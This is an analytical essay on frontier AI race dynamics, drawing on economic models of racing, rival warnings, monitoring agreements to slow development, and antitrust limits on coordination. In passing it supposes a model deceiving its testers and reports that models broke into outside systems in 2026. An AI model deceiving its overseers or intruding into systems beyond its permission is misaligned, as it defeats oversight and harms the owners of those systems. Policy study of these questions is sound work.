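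When more than a certain number of firms compete, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

The effect of resources also depends on the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources can make a catastrophe less likely when there are few firms, because they can pursue both speed and safety, but makes it more likely when there are many. An analyst who sees developers' computing power double therefore can't tell from that alone whether the race has become more dangerous.

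In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies the pressure to race. In his scenario, three developers go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of compute they put into capability research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. Several inputs, including the 75 percent, are assumptions, so the results show how much a common limit could matter and are not a forecast. A developer that slowed down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would only partly slow down in response.

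One of Gan's results is that if every developer published its research findings at once, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. This may be an argument for publishing methods, which rivals can use to build similar models. It doesn't extend to publishing scores, because a rival that learns only a model's score still has to find out how to build one like it. Gan also accepts that in practice publication is late and incomplete, and that it helps foreign competitors.

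Theorists disagree about which gaps between rivals are the most dangerous. When capabilities are public in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, close races are the most dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, players can wait and learn how to reduce the risk before using a technology. A hostile and fairly capable follower may then gamble on an unsafe version, and the danger falls if the follower catches up. A weak or only moderately hostile follower waits.

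The main finding of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), stated in its title, gives some support for worrying about followers. If companies react in the same way, a ranking may do the most harm when it shows a company that it has just fallen behind. However, an idealised experiment is weak evidence of how a company with lawyers, a board and a safety team would behave.

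### Why a rival may not believe a warning

A developer that discovers a danger could warn its rivals, but they might not trust the warning. Suppose Anthropic said its newest model had begun to deceive its testers, and proposed to OpenAI that both companies stop training. OpenAI might reasonably wonder whether Anthropic had found a real danger or wanted time to catch up.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two developers, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because both fear losing their place in the race, they demand too much evidence before acting, and even a compelling warning may not lead them to act together. If a developer discloses only its most alarming results, its rival may also stop trusting the shared evidence.

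Rivals are most likely to believe a developer's warning when they are close to being able to verify it. But a leader's warning would be most useful to followers that haven't yet built anything similar, and they are the least able to check it. An outside evaluator could help by repeating the test behind the warning on the leader's model and reporting the result to everyone.

Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a limited disaster makes little difference to a winner-takes-all race unless it leads to something, such as liability for damage, that changes what developers gain. Such a disaster can even speed up the race if a developer thinks its own chances are better than its rival's. Events in 2026 give this some support. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training after their models broke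 into outside systems, but both released stronger models within months.

### Checking an agreement to slow down

The best theoretical case for tracking comes from models in which companies can watch one another and respond. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can reward restraint or punish cheating. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by contrast, two firms can change their development speed at any time, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. Whenever the better AI model is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

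If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, self-interest alone leads them to move only as fast as safety knowledge allows. In between, either outcome is possible, and restraint lasts only if each firm believes the other would respond to cheating by racing.

Secrecy weakens that threat. If a firm can hide its progress for a time *L*, it can race during that time while its rival keeps to the agreed pace, and it will gain:

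hidden lead = *L* × (1 − *g*)

Suppose safety knowledge advances at half of full speed and a developer can hide a model for four months, about as long as Anthropic held back Mythos. A developer that cheated would gain two months' worth of full-speed progress before its rival could react. If an evaluator working inside the company could reveal the cheating within two weeks, the gain would be only one week's worth. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using such evaluators, for example METR, because a shorter delay lets restraint survive in more situations. A public ranking of released models would barely shorten the delay.

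Good monitoring isn't enough, however. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by the same two economists, a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. Both firms may then race forever, because neither expects the other to stop, so neither stops and there is nothing for monitoring to detect.

Monitors can also make mistakes. If a monthly check wrongly reports cheating 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 percent (1 − 0.95¹²). An agreement that collapsed at the first alarm would probably not last two years. The companies would need time to investigate before anyone responded, and better evidence than benchmark scores, which are too imprecise to show a delay of a few weeks. Training logs and records of chip use would be far more informative.

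An agreement also needs a limit that someone can check. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it sets no limit on speed. Auditors could confirm that every signatory had complied without learning whether any had slowed down.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager describe a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself and so need less policing than other bargains. When the rewards for being first are high, whether it can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is. Negotiators would therefore need a good estimate of the lead before they started.

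### Rankings, safety practice and confidential reports

Trackers can choose what to publish and who gets the rest. Developers can learn little from a public ranking of released models that they couldn't learn by testing rivals' products themselves. The ranking probably affects the race mainly through investors, customers and job applicants, who also read it and may put pressure on a company that has slipped. Defenders don't need a ranking because they plan with dates and lags, which a tracker can publish without ranking the companies.

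Publishing safety practices creates a different kind of competition, in which developers might gain customers or a better reputation by being careful. The models in Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. leave out these benefits and treat information only as knowledge of capability. Policies that depend on what rivals do, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, also require information about rivals' safeguards. This information can do harm if it describes a weakness in enough detail for attackers to use it, or if companies treat a careless rival as an excuse. A tracker can reduce the first danger by reporting that a safeguard failed without explaining how.

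Some proposals mix information about developers' safety with information about their speed. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a plan modelled on banking rules, in which developers would publish their compute use, safety results and incident counts. Safety results and incident counts help readers judge how careful a developer is, but compute use shows rivals how fast it may be moving.

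Unreleased capabilities and training schedules are best suited to confidential reports to a third party. Participants in the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported a tiered system, in which the public gets general findings and trusted technical bodies get the details. They also suggested legal protection for companies that report risks early. Without it, a company's lawyers would have good reason to advise against reporting. OpenAI could have sent its perplexity chart, which showed competitors that the company had a stronger model in reserve, to a trusted technical body first.

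A third party can also notice patterns across developers that no single company can. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes an alert when the same type of jailbreak works on models from two or more developers within a set period, or when several developers cross a dangerous-capability threshold at about the same time. The body receiving the reports could send the alert without naming the developers.

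One drawback of confidentiality is that the public has to trust the third party's judgement and can't see what it has missed. The argument for secrecy can also be taken too far. *AI race*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that if people come to believe that ignorance is safest, teams may become secretive and find it harder to trust one another. Agreements to slow down would then be harder to reach.

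### What competition law allows

Competition law limits what companies can tell each other. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit agreements between competitors that restrict competition. Exchanging information can break these laws even if nobody fixes a price, because it can help companies predict and match each other's behaviour. Future prices, planned capacity and release dates are among the riskiest things to share, but a company needs to know about a rival's capacity and release dates to tell whether that rival is slowing down.

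An agreement to delay new models is riskier still, since it could look like a plan to limit supply. A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly designed structures. A law requiring every developer to slow down would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal among themselves.

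*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside AI companies that working together on safety could attract scrutiny from competition regulators. It quotes Anthropic asking regulators to explain what current law permits. Sharing technical warnings is legally much safer than sharing business plans. In 2014 the US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and a warning about a new jailbreak is similar.

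The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, works mostly within this safer area. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. xAI and the Chinese developers were not members. The announced subjects don't include prices, training schedules or release plans, so members couldn't use the agreement to check whether a rival had slowed down.

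Companies often share sensitive business data as averages compiled by a third party, but this works badly in an industry with so few leading companies. US antitrust guidance for health care, withdrawn in 2023, treated such surveys as safe if the data were over three months old and came from at least five companies, none of which supplied more than a quarter of the total. If only OpenAI and Anthropic took part, each could work out the other's figure from the average and its own. An evaluator could instead answer one narrow question, such as whether a training run had started before an agreed date, and keep everything else confidential.
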